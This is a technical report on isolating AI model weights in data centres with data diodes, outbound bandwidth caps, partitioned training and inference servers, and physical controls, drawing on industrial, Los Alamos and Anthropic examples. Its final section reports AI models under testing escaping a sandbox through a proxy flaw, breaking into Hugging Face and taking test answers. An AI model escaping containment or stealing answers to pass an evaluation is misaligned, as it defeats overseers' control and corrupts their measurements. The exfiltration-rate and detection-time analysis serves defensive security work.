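Reinforcement learning is much more demanding. Inference servers generate trial answers, a program scores them, and training servers adjust the weights to favour the better answers. The inference servers then need the new weights so that their next answers come from a recent version of the model, as Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*. This cycle repeats hundreds of times or more.

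These transfers can now take only seconds. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of about a trillion parameters. The paper's own system sent Kimi-K2, a model of that size, from 256 training accelerators to 128 inference accelerators in 1.2 seconds. Moonshot AI's *checkpoint engine* takes about 20 seconds for the same model, but it updates thousands of accelerators. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports about 2 seconds for models of several terabytes. Jiang and colleagues tested a 2.05-terabyte version of Kimi-K2 on 512 accelerators and reported the transfer time relative to an ideal, which works out to roughly 2.7 seconds by their formula.

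The fastest systems use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Each training accelerator sends its part of the model directly to the accelerators that need it, so hundreds of links carry data at once. A diode would force all that traffic through a few fibres. Matching Licker and colleagues' transfer of a terabyte in 1.2 seconds would require 6.7 terabits per second, or almost 670 diodes at 10 gigabits per second each.

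A less ambitious operator might deliver 1 terabyte every minute. That is about 133 gigabits per second, which would take 14 such diodes, or 17 with 25 percent repair data. The hardware is feasible, but the delay may waste a lot of accelerator time. If one round of generating and learning takes three minutes and the accelerators then wait a minute for the new weights, they are idle a quarter of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that accelerators in one production workload spent up to 27 percent of their time waiting for weight transfers, so this problem exists even without a partition.

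Some training methods avoid the wait by letting inference servers keep using the old weights while the new ones arrive, so the trial answers come from a slightly outdated model. According to Jiang and colleagues, mathematical corrections can compensate for this, but they need extra estimation and tuning, so developers don't always prefer them.

The proxies on either side of a diode would also add copying. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues found that staging the weights in ordinary memory on both sides raised the average idle time per update from 0.14 to 0.61 seconds. Older methods that pass weights through a storage system are much slower. *Laminar* (2025) reports that converting one 4-gigabyte piece of a model for transfer took about 8 seconds, and moving it over an ordinary TCP network took another 10 to 20. The example model has 250 such pieces, which would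 take between 75 minutes and two hours if sent one after another.

Sending only the changes would help far more than adding diodes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a method that reduces each update to between 1/32 and 1/54 of its full size, or about 1/100 with compression, without altering the result. This would cut the flow from 133 gigabits per second to between 1.3 and 4.2, which one 10-gigabit diode could carry. However, each update builds on the previous one, so losing one would corrupt all the later ones. Because the sender can't receive receipts through a diode, it would have to resend the complete weights at intervals.

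### Why training and inference may have to share a partition

Even if the updates fit through a diode, reinforcement learning needs a return path, because the training servers learn from trial answers produced on the inference servers. If the training servers are beside the weight store, this path reopens the side the diode was meant to protect. The transfer software also relies on two-way communication. WeightBridge, for example, first collects a map from each training and inference server showing which parts of the model that server holds or needs. Engineers could replace the maps with a fixed plan, but they would have to update it by hand whenever the layout changed.

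Separating the trainer from its inference servers would also protect little, because training servers hold the full weights too. It makes more sense to put both in one partition, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does with its Weight Enclaves. Public-facing servers can go in a second partition that receives finished models through a diode.

Partitioning makes the cluster less flexible to operate. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single inference system that handles reinforcement learning, internal work and customer traffic, and can start a new deployment in seconds. With two partitions, servers that are idle at night in the public partition can't help with training. The developer also has to give up cheap outside capacity. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that uses temporary machines outside the training cluster, each of which requests the latest weights as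 soon as it becomes available. Each of these machines would hold another copy of the model outside the boundary.

### How much delay users would notice

Streamed text, which users see as the model writes it, needs very little bandwidth. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, reported that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, sent a single user up to about 423 tokens per second. That is about 14 kilobits per second of plain text. At full load, each accelerator handled 2,808 tokens per second. If all of those were output, eight racks of 72 accelerators would send about 52 megabits per second.

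Message headers can easily take up more bandwidth than the text. If every token is sent in its own message with a standard 320-bit header, the same eight racks send about 570 megabits per second. Combining ten tokens in each message, as Greenblatt proposed, removes most of this overhead but delays the first token until the tenth is ready. LMSYS measured about 113 tokens per second for a single user without speculative decoding, and at that speed the delay is about 80 milliseconds. A guard that sends a message every 10 milliseconds adds at most another 10 milliseconds, provided the next message has room for the tokens.

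Few readers would notice a delay of 90 milliseconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about six tokens a second, far fewer than the model writes. The model also takes time to produce its first token. When Licker and colleagues tested a 235-billion-parameter model, this took 214 milliseconds for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and almost 17 seconds for one of about 128,000.

Two design choices could make the delay much worse. The first is a guard that has to see a complete answer before releasing any of it, which would end streaming. At 113 tokens per second, a 500-word answer would then appear all at once after almost seven seconds. The second is a line with no spare capacity. If an operator sets the cap at exactly the average demand and demand doubles for an hour, a backlog builds up and the last answer arrives an hour late. A burst allowance prevents this but gives a thief more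 capacity to send data out.

### Why cached results should stay inside

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates keys and values for each token, which are sets of numbers it will need again for every new token it generates. It keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. Many services now process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so the cache has to move between them.

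Based on the page sizes that Licker and colleagues give, a prompt of about 16,000 tokens produces roughly 3.2 gigabytes of cache in their test model, almost 50,000 times the size of the prompt as plain text. Their system sends each layer's part of the cache while the model is still computing the next layer, so the transfer adds almost no delay. Over an outgoing line of 1 megabit per second, the same cache would take about seven hours to send.

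A boundary between the two groups of servers would therefore need a very fast link, which a thief could use to steal the model. *SmartGen* (2026) notes that cache transfers can overload even the fast RDMA networks inside a data centre. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) explores sending caches between data centres. Newer model designs need about a tenth as much bandwidth, and sending only the longest prompts to the remote site brings the demand below 100 gigabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could still copy the example model out in 80 seconds.

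The partition should therefore contain both groups of servers, plus storage for any caches the operator wants to reuse. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion and treats two linked pods as the usual smallest unit. A diode between the groups would also fail because it would block replies the servers need. In Licker and colleagues' system, the servers regularly check that their partners are still running, and a server that cancels a request must wait for confirmation before it reuses the memory.

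### Logs and alarms

Operators monitor their servers constantly, and the readings use more bandwidth than the model's answers. If 1,000 servers each sent out 1 kilobyte of readings per second, the total would be 8 megabits per second, almost three times the traffic of the example service. Detailed logs could also hide stolen data.

It is better to keep the full logs inside, with the staff or software that examine them, and send out only short alarms in a fixed format. A 64-bit status code from each of the 1,000 servers every minute adds up to about 1 kilobit per second, or 4 gigabytes a year. An intruder on a server could send a false "all well", so the people outside shouldn't rely on these codes to detect a break-in.

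Guo and Tomlinson say that data centres often need to record prompts and answers for security and audits. Prompts and answers already pass through the front end, so it can record them without adding to the outflow.

### Patches, debugging and repairs

Patches can enter through the diode as weights do, but the SL5 standard requires enclave code to be tested and signed, which takes time. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack using it has fallen steeply since 2018. While a patch is being checked, the partition blocks most direct attacks but not malicious prompts. Neither document estimates how many days the checks would add.

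Partitioning makes debugging harder because engineers normally log in remotely and copy a crashed machine's memory. Copying the memory of one 80-gigabyte accelerator over a 1-megabit-per-second line would take more than seven days, and the copy would contain part of the weights. Engineers could try to reproduce the fault outside with a harmless model, but some faults appear only with the real model at full load. They have to debug those inside the secure area, and under the SL5 standard every attempted fix needs another round of testing and signing.

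Hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Because the SL5 standard doesn't allow anyone to work alone in its secure rooms, each repair needs at least two cleared people. If a repair takes two hours, one failure a day takes up four hours of staff time. One failure an hour takes up 96 hours of staff time a day, the equivalent of 12 people working full shifts.

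Staff can save time by repairing machines in batches. If one server fails each day in a cluster of 1,000 and a team enters once a week, at most seven servers are waiting for repair. But one failed server can stop the whole group that shares its copy of the model. With four servers to a group, the loss could reach 28 servers, or 2.8 percent of the total, which an operator can tolerate with planning. Broken parts that may contain weights can't go back to the manufacturer, so the operator has to destroy them and buy replacements.

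### Returning to an earlier version

An operator who finds that a new model behaves badly wants the old one back quickly. The staging server should therefore keep the previous version, which takes one more terabyte of disk space. A server group can reload the old model in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

The command to switch back to an earlier model has to come through the diode, so the operator gets no acknowledgement. The check that stops an attacker from resending an old model would also reject a legitimate rollback, so the operator needs a separate signed command, which can be sent repeatedly in case one copy is lost. Staff can then send test questions through the front end to see which model answers. If they get no response, someone has to go to the servers in person.

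Updating the model or rolling it back makes the stored KV caches useless. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* empties them at every weight update so that no answer mixes results from two versions. Users with long conversations would have to wait while the servers process their conversations again.

### Agents and their tools

An AI agent calls tools, such as a web search, a browser or a program that runs code. If those tools run outside the partition, each call leaves through the guard and each result comes back in. An agent that makes 200 calls of 100 tokens each during a task sends out about 80 kilobytes, the equivalent of 27 answers of 500 words each. If each result is 10 kilobytes, 2 megabytes come back in.

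This imbalance suits a partition with a fast incoming link and a slow outgoing one. A browser agent fits especially well because it receives large screenshots and sends back short commands. The added delay is also modest. If the guards add a tenth of a second to each call, 200 calls add 20 seconds to a task that might run for an hour. Jiang and colleagues note that isolated workspaces and outside services already cause most of the waiting in agent tasks.

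Coding agents fit less well because they may write and rewrite whole files. If the files are kept outside the partitioned network, every version has to leave it. Moving the workspace into a neighbouring partition avoids this, but cuts the workspace off from the internet. Building or testing a program often involves downloading other software, so the operator would have to keep local copies and update them through a diode.

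Web access also lets a thief choose where to send stolen data, because data hidden in a search term or web address can go to any website the agent visits. The returned pages may contain malicious instructions, just as prompts can.

Because the SL5 Network is air-gapped, agents on it cannot access the live web. They could search a screened, stored copy of selected websites, which would work for textbooks and older research but not for today's news.

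### More than one site

The SL5 standard confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. This is manageable for finished models, which staff can carry to a second site on an encrypted drive. Delivering 1 terabyte this way in one day is equivalent to an average transfer rate of 93 megabits per second. The two sites may run different versions in the meantime.

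If one site fails, the other can take over its users, but it has to reprocess their conversations because the failed site's caches are lost. Its outgoing line must also be fast enough to serve both sites' users. Suppose each site normally sends half of the example service's 3 megabits per second. To cover a failure, each line must be able to carry the full 3, so an intruder who controls both sites could send out 6. An operator could instead cap both lines at a lower speed and let staff raise one cap in an emergency, accepting slow service until they do.

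The paired encryption devices on the SL5 Network's links to remote offices make outages more likely, because a link goes down if either device fails. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time, a link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with just under nine with one device. The SL5 Task Force lists backup arrangements for these devices as an open question.

Partitioning does the most harm to training that spans several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together almost in real time. Sites that exchange updates every ten seconds make 8,640 exchanges a day, while a daily courier allows one. Reinforcement learning might tolerate the delay better than other training, since inference servers can work with older weights, but current systems aim for a lag of seconds, far less than a day. The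 developer may have to keep each training run at a single site, where power supply and floor space would limit its size.

### Costs and use cases

The equipment is probably a small part of the cost. At $100,000 each, the 14 diodes needed to carry 1 terabyte a minute would cost $1.4 million, or about 4 percent of the $32 million that MIRI assumed for eight racks. MIRI estimated that shielding would add less than 1 percent. Idle accelerators can cost much more. If those racks spent 27 percent of their time waiting for weights, the loss would be equivalent to leaving $8.6 million of hardware idle. The SL5 standard includes no cost estimates for extra staff, slower repairs or delayed research, which may be the largest costs.

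The table gives a rough judgement for three uses: a public service with an outbound cap, research on a network like the SL5 one, and a classified service that runs finished models with software that rarely changes.

| Burden | Public chat service | Internal research | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight delivery | Low: occasional releases through a diode | Low if training and inference share a partition, very high otherwise | Low: rare updates by diode or drive |
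| Answers and delay | Low for text, high for images and sudden peaks | Low if researchers analyse results inside | Low: few users |
| Agents and web access | Moderate: tools can run outside, but each call uses the cap | High: no live web, and generated code has to cross the boundary | Moderate: users have to accept stored or approved sources |
| Patches and debugging | High: the software changes often | High: every change to enclave code needs testing and signing | Moderate: few changes, but slow repairs to the software |
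| Hardware failures | Moderate: spare servers and regular visits | High: one failure can interrupt a training run | Moderate: cleared staff are already on site |
| Several sites | Moderate: each site needs spare outgoing capacity | Very high for a training run across sites | Low: each site can run its own copy |

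## Experience with data diodes and isolated AI deployments

Power companies and armed forces have long accepted unconfirmed data transfers, hand-carried updates and slow repairs on their isolated networks. Government organisations developed the first data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s, when they needed to move more data than staff could easily carry across an air gap. AI companies have much less experience with isolated networks, and they have published only part of it.

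### Rules for power plants and railways

A federal regulation requires operators of American nuclear plants to provide "high assurance" that their computers and networks are adequately protected against cyber attacks. This is less specific than the requirement to use diodes that some accounts describe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes regulatory guides describing ways to comply that its staff consider acceptable. The guide on this subject is the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). The NRC stated in a proposed revision, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5061* (2018), that operators don't have to follow such guides. The final revision, the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), clarified the advice on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't expose the equipment.

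An operator who chooses a method other than the one in the NRC's guide still has to satisfy the regulation, so most have good reason to take the guide seriously. Diode makers use this in their marketing. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), for example, lists compliance with the guide first among its product's benefits.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security rules, known as CIP, for the power grid. According to OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, these rules emphasise minimising and strictly controlling incoming access. An operator whose only link is an outgoing diode has no incoming connection whose configuration it must defend at audits. OPSWAT has an interest in this reading because it sells diodes, but the reduction in audit work is plausible.

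In 2013, a working group led by ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, ruled out firewalls between the most critical class of industrial network and any less critical one, allowing only one-way technology to connect them. The class includes railway switching systems, where a false command could cause a collision. In 2018, Siemens Mobility released a one-way gateway for such equipment. It picks up data by electromagnetic induction instead of light.

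In plants and railways, the diode usually points outwards. In defence, it usually points inwards, towards the more secret network.

| Setting | Usual direction | What the one-way link protects |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Control network to office network | Equipment, from an intruder's commands |
| Railway | Switching network to monitoring systems | Switches and signals, from an intruder's commands |
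| Election | Counting system to public results page | The count, from tampering |
| Defence | Less secret network to more secret network | Secrets, from leaving |
| Weight delivery | Weight store to inference partition | Master copies, from an intruder on an inference server |

For the weight store, the diode that delivers weights works like one at a power plant, because it lets data out and blocks incoming commands. For the inference partition, it works like one in defence, because it brings data into a network that holds secrets. The path for answers has no counterpart in the other rows, because it runs from a network that holds secrets to the public.

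### Why plant readings are easier to send than answers

Owl Cyber Defense supplied a data diode to a nuclear plant whose office staff wanted to see its readings. The diode carried readings to the office network from the plant's historian, a database of time-stamped measurements, and from equipment that uses Modbus, a common industrial protocol. No data could pass through it from the office network back to the plant.

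Suppose an engineer in the office wants to know how hot a pump was last Tuesday. With ordinary software, the engineer's computer would send a query to the historian, but a diode that points outwards would block it. The usual solution is to keep a second copy of the database:

1. A computer on the plant side reads each new record from the historian. It also polls the Modbus equipment, which sends a reading only when another device asks for one.
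2. It sends the records through the diode.
3. A computer on the office side adds them to its own copy of the database.
4. The engineer queries the copy, so the question never has to reach the plant.

An AI company can't do the same with a language model. To answer questions outside the partition without sending them in, it would have to put a copy of the model outside, which the partition is supposed to prevent. The plant can publish its database because the office is allowed to see everything in it. The plant needs to protect its equipment, which a database query can't operate.

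Plant readings differ from AI data mainly in that losing one matters less and checking one is easier. If a temperature reading gets lost, another follows a second later, whereas a weight file has to arrive complete. Readings are easier to check than a language model's answers because a program can reject any pump temperature outside a fixed range, while an answer can be almost any text. The difference in volume is less important. For example, 10,000 sensors that each produce 100 bits per second would need 1 megabit per second, about a third of what the example AI service needs for its answers.

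ST Engineering, a company in Singapore, has built a gateway that combines several diodes with software to carry web requests and replies in real time. The company says it protects a secure network from both malicious input and leaks. An AI service exchanges data in a similar way, which suggests that prompts and answers could cross a pair of diodes without unusual engineering effort. Keeping the weights inside the network would still depend on the software or on a limit on the outgoing line.

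### Speeds, certificates and known failures

In 2019, the company Controlled Interfaces demonstrated a one-way link at 100 gigabits per second, ten times the speed of the faster Fox Crypto diode. The link used ordinary transceivers (the parts that send and receive light) in a pair of commercial network switches.

The disadvantage of this design is that a network switch contains a great deal of software, while the Fox Crypto device contains none. An attacker who took over the switches still couldn't send light back, because there is no return fibre, but could corrupt or delay the weights. Evaluators would also have far more to examine. Military buyers may require extensive outside certification while industrial buyers may require none, so the amount of evidence behind two products sold as diodes can differ greatly.

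Some products called data diodes are not diodes in the strict sense. The German companies Infodas and Genua, for example, sell "logical" diodes, in which a very small operating system enforces the direction of traffic. These can be faster than hardware diodes, but like any software diode, they provide a weaker guarantee.

As of 2015, there were no publicly reported cases of an attacker making a diode carry traffic backwards. This is consistent with the hardware, which can physically send data only one way, and a diode has no rules for an administrator to get wrong, as a firewall does. But diodes were uncommon then, and organisations with secret networks rarely publish their failures. The lack of reported cases also applies only to the diode itself, which an attacker can bypass through a contractor's laptop or a forgotten maintenance cable. The computers on either side of the diode also need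 updates, and the vendor often has to maintain them, which brings another outsider into the building.

Industrial experience also comes from networks where only a few well-known flows cross the boundary. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training clusters and found that the standards were not designed for them. The standards focus on traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between accelerators, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. The foundation also described checkpoints, which are saved so that a training run can recover from a failure, as portable copies of the model. A diode beside the main weight store does not protect checkpoints left on ordinary storage.

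### A frontier model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory has run an OpenAI model on a closed network since 2025. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a reasoning model.

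Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on a classified network. The laboratory installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 chips that combine a processor and an AI accelerator, and 920 that have no accelerator. Researchers at two other nuclear laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, share the machine. Vox reports that they use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT.

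The sources disagree about when Venado joined the classified network. Vox gives August. The laboratory's August announcement says the move happened "earlier this year", and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes it as under way. The weights may therefore have arrived before the move was complete. If so, the classified network wasn't the only reason for using briefcases. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid sending the file over any network where someone could intercept it. Neither Vox nor the laboratory mentions whether the drives were encrypted, so it is unclear how much a thief could have gained by stealing a briefcase.

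This deployment avoids the hardest part of a public service, which is sending answers out to the public, because its users read them inside the closed network. It resembles Srinivasan and Vasu's terminal, but at the scale of three laboratories. The laboratory built the network to protect nuclear secrets, and the same walls, guards and clearances now protect the weights. OpenAI still takes on a new risk, because a full copy of its model is now in a building it doesn't control.

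Venado first served many kinds of science, and moving it to the secure network cut off a number of projects. This was a large drawback of isolation, and it had little to do with equipment at the boundary. Vox describes the lost access as a major reason for two further supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which the laboratory planned to introduce in summer 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less classified work. An AI company that moved its best accelerators into a partition might likewise have to buy more for users outside it.

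Support is also harder. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it promised AI safety consultations from researchers with security clearances, which suggests that engineers without clearances may be unable to help when something goes wrong.

The restrictions don't seem to have deterred staff from using the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly staff came to depend on it. This is one manager's impression, but it suggests that a model without live web access can still be very useful to researchers who have their own data.

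Neither account mentions a diode or explains how newer weights reach Venado, how often they arrive, or who tests them first. Carrying them in another briefcase would be enough for a model that changes a few times a year.

Sandia chose a much lighter form of separation for less sensitive work. Sandia Lab News reports that in May 2024 the laboratory gave its employees SandiaAI Chat, a separate instance of ChatGPT in Sandia's own section of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Staff could use it for sensitive but unclassified questions. This arrangement mainly protects Sandia's questions, and it didn't require bringing model weights to the laboratory.

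Public accounts of classified systems are also selective. When van der Weij started a discussion of the Vox article on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected most of the relevant information to be classified and asked why officials had released this part. The briefcases are an example of how one company delivered one model, and other classified deployments may work differently.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

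Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a limit on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the company's model weights. The limit is one of more than 100 new security controls that Anthropic introduced around the release of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and more experimental than the other measures it highlighted, many of which follow established practice.

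AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is part of Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3, but the two levels address similar attackers. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders without access to the weights, but not insiders with that access or states that specifically target the company. RAND makes a cap on outflow optional at SL3 and requires one only at SL4, so Anthropic began working on one earlier than RAND's scale requires.

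Anthropic did not give a figure for its bandwidth limit or specify whether hardware or software enforces it. The company wanted a limit low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to send out the weights before someone noticed. In May 2025 the limit was not yet that low, but Anthropic expected to reach that point "over time". According to its announcement, when staff see unusual use of bandwidth, security systems can block the suspicious traffic.

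This aim gives a way to choose the cap. The theft has to take longer than *D*, the time in seconds that the company needs to detect and stop a thief. For a thief who uses the whole line, the earlier formula for the time of a theft then becomes

*R* < *S* / (*c* × *D*)

The table uses the 144-gigabyte compressed copy of the example model.

| Time to detect and stop the thief | Highest cap | 500-word answers per day, as plain text |
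|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.9 megabits per second | 6.9 million |
| 30 days | 440 kilobits per second | 1.6 million |
| 180 days | 74 kilobits per second | 270,000 |

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Chinese state hacking groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. A company that feared such an attacker would have to start from the bottom row of the table. With the 22-fold compression of answers that Rinberg and colleagues measured, the slowest line in the table could carry almost 6 million answers a day, more than half of what the example service needs.

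Anthropic reported that limiting the outflow also improved its staff's ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because they first had to find out which data was leaving and why. This benefit, which the calculation leaves out, can make a cap worth introducing even if it is too high to delay a thief for long.

Two details weaken the protection. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. If one exempt connection can carry large files at full speed, the limits on the others provide little protection. Anthropic also allows partners to run its models on their own systems if they introduce equivalent controls. A partner's copy of the weights is as valuable to a thief as Anthropic's own, but Anthropic's examples of these controls include audit logs, penetration tests and logical separation, and no limit on outgoing bandwidth.

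The other main protection for the weights is a two-person rule. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account much less useful, but an intruder who already controls an inference server can read the weights in its memory without approval.

Anthropic's staffing figures are a rare indication of how much work such measures take. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. Those employees were defending against attackers less capable than a determined state, and without an air gap. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to restrict the weights to air-gapped networks, and described the bandwidth limits as a step towards that.

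Anthropic's published measures do not include a diode for delivering weights, and companies have little pressure to explain what they do use. IAPS consulted 21 security experts and found no security standard specific to AI data centres, though the drafts from NIST and the SL5 Task Force may begin to fill that gap. It also noted that most AI companies don't have to report incidents. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. The lack of public reports of stolen weights is therefore weak evidence that current limits work.

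### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Dutta argues in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that one-way hardware would have blocked the attack at every stage. Dutta works in marketing at OPSWAT, so the article also serves as advertising for the company.

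The boundary that failed was a software proxy. The test environment used it to fetch software packages, and it was supposed to allow connections only to approved destinations, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in it. Dutta is right that a software rule offers less certainty than a missing fibre. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally restrict risky cyber activity, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Containment therefore depended more than usual on the network boundary.

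Dutta describes stolen passwords and test answers but mentions no theft of model weights. In Dutta's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face probably hosted material for the test, such as datasets or solutions, and took the answers from its production database.

Dutta's remedy calls for a "fully islanded environment with no physical path out", in which an internal library of approved software receives new packages through a diode. The lack of an outward path would keep the models in. The diode only makes it easier to bring software in, and staff could do this more slowly with discs. The models also couldn't request a package that nobody had thought to include, which might change the results of the test.

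The proposal also keeps an authoritative "golden copy" of sensitive data in a protected zone and sends approved copies into the AI environment through a diode. As with a weight store, this protects the original from tampering but does not keep the copies secret once they have crossed.

A completely isolated network is realistic for a test in which nobody outside needs a live answer. It isn't possible for a public AI service, or for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting files that the public uploads and downloads.

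The breach also shows that an outbound cap does little against an AI system that acts through text, because the commands a model writes are tiny compared with its weights. Dutta mentions thousands of individual actions. If there were 10,000 actions of 100 tokens each, the commands would total 4 megabytes of plain text, which a 1 megabit per second line could carry in 32 seconds. A cap tight enough to protect the weights for months would not have slowed this attack noticeably. To stop it, OpenAI would have needed a stronger boundary around the machines where the commands ran, which can be separate from the servers that hold the weights.

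The dates are more relevant to weight theft. According to Dutta's timeline, the models reached the internet on 11 July and OpenAI publicly confirmed its responsibility on 21 July, so OpenAI took at most ten days to find out. In that time, a 1-megabit-per-second line can carry 108 gigabytes, which is three-quarters of the 144-gigabyte copy of the example model and slightly more than a copy compressed tenfold. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion before OpenAI raised any alarm, but if a thief were sending weights to a private server, there would be no outside victim to notice.

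During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like attacks. Its staff used an open model on their own machines instead. Investigators inside an air-gapped partition couldn't call an outside service, so the operator would have to install and test an open model there before an incident.
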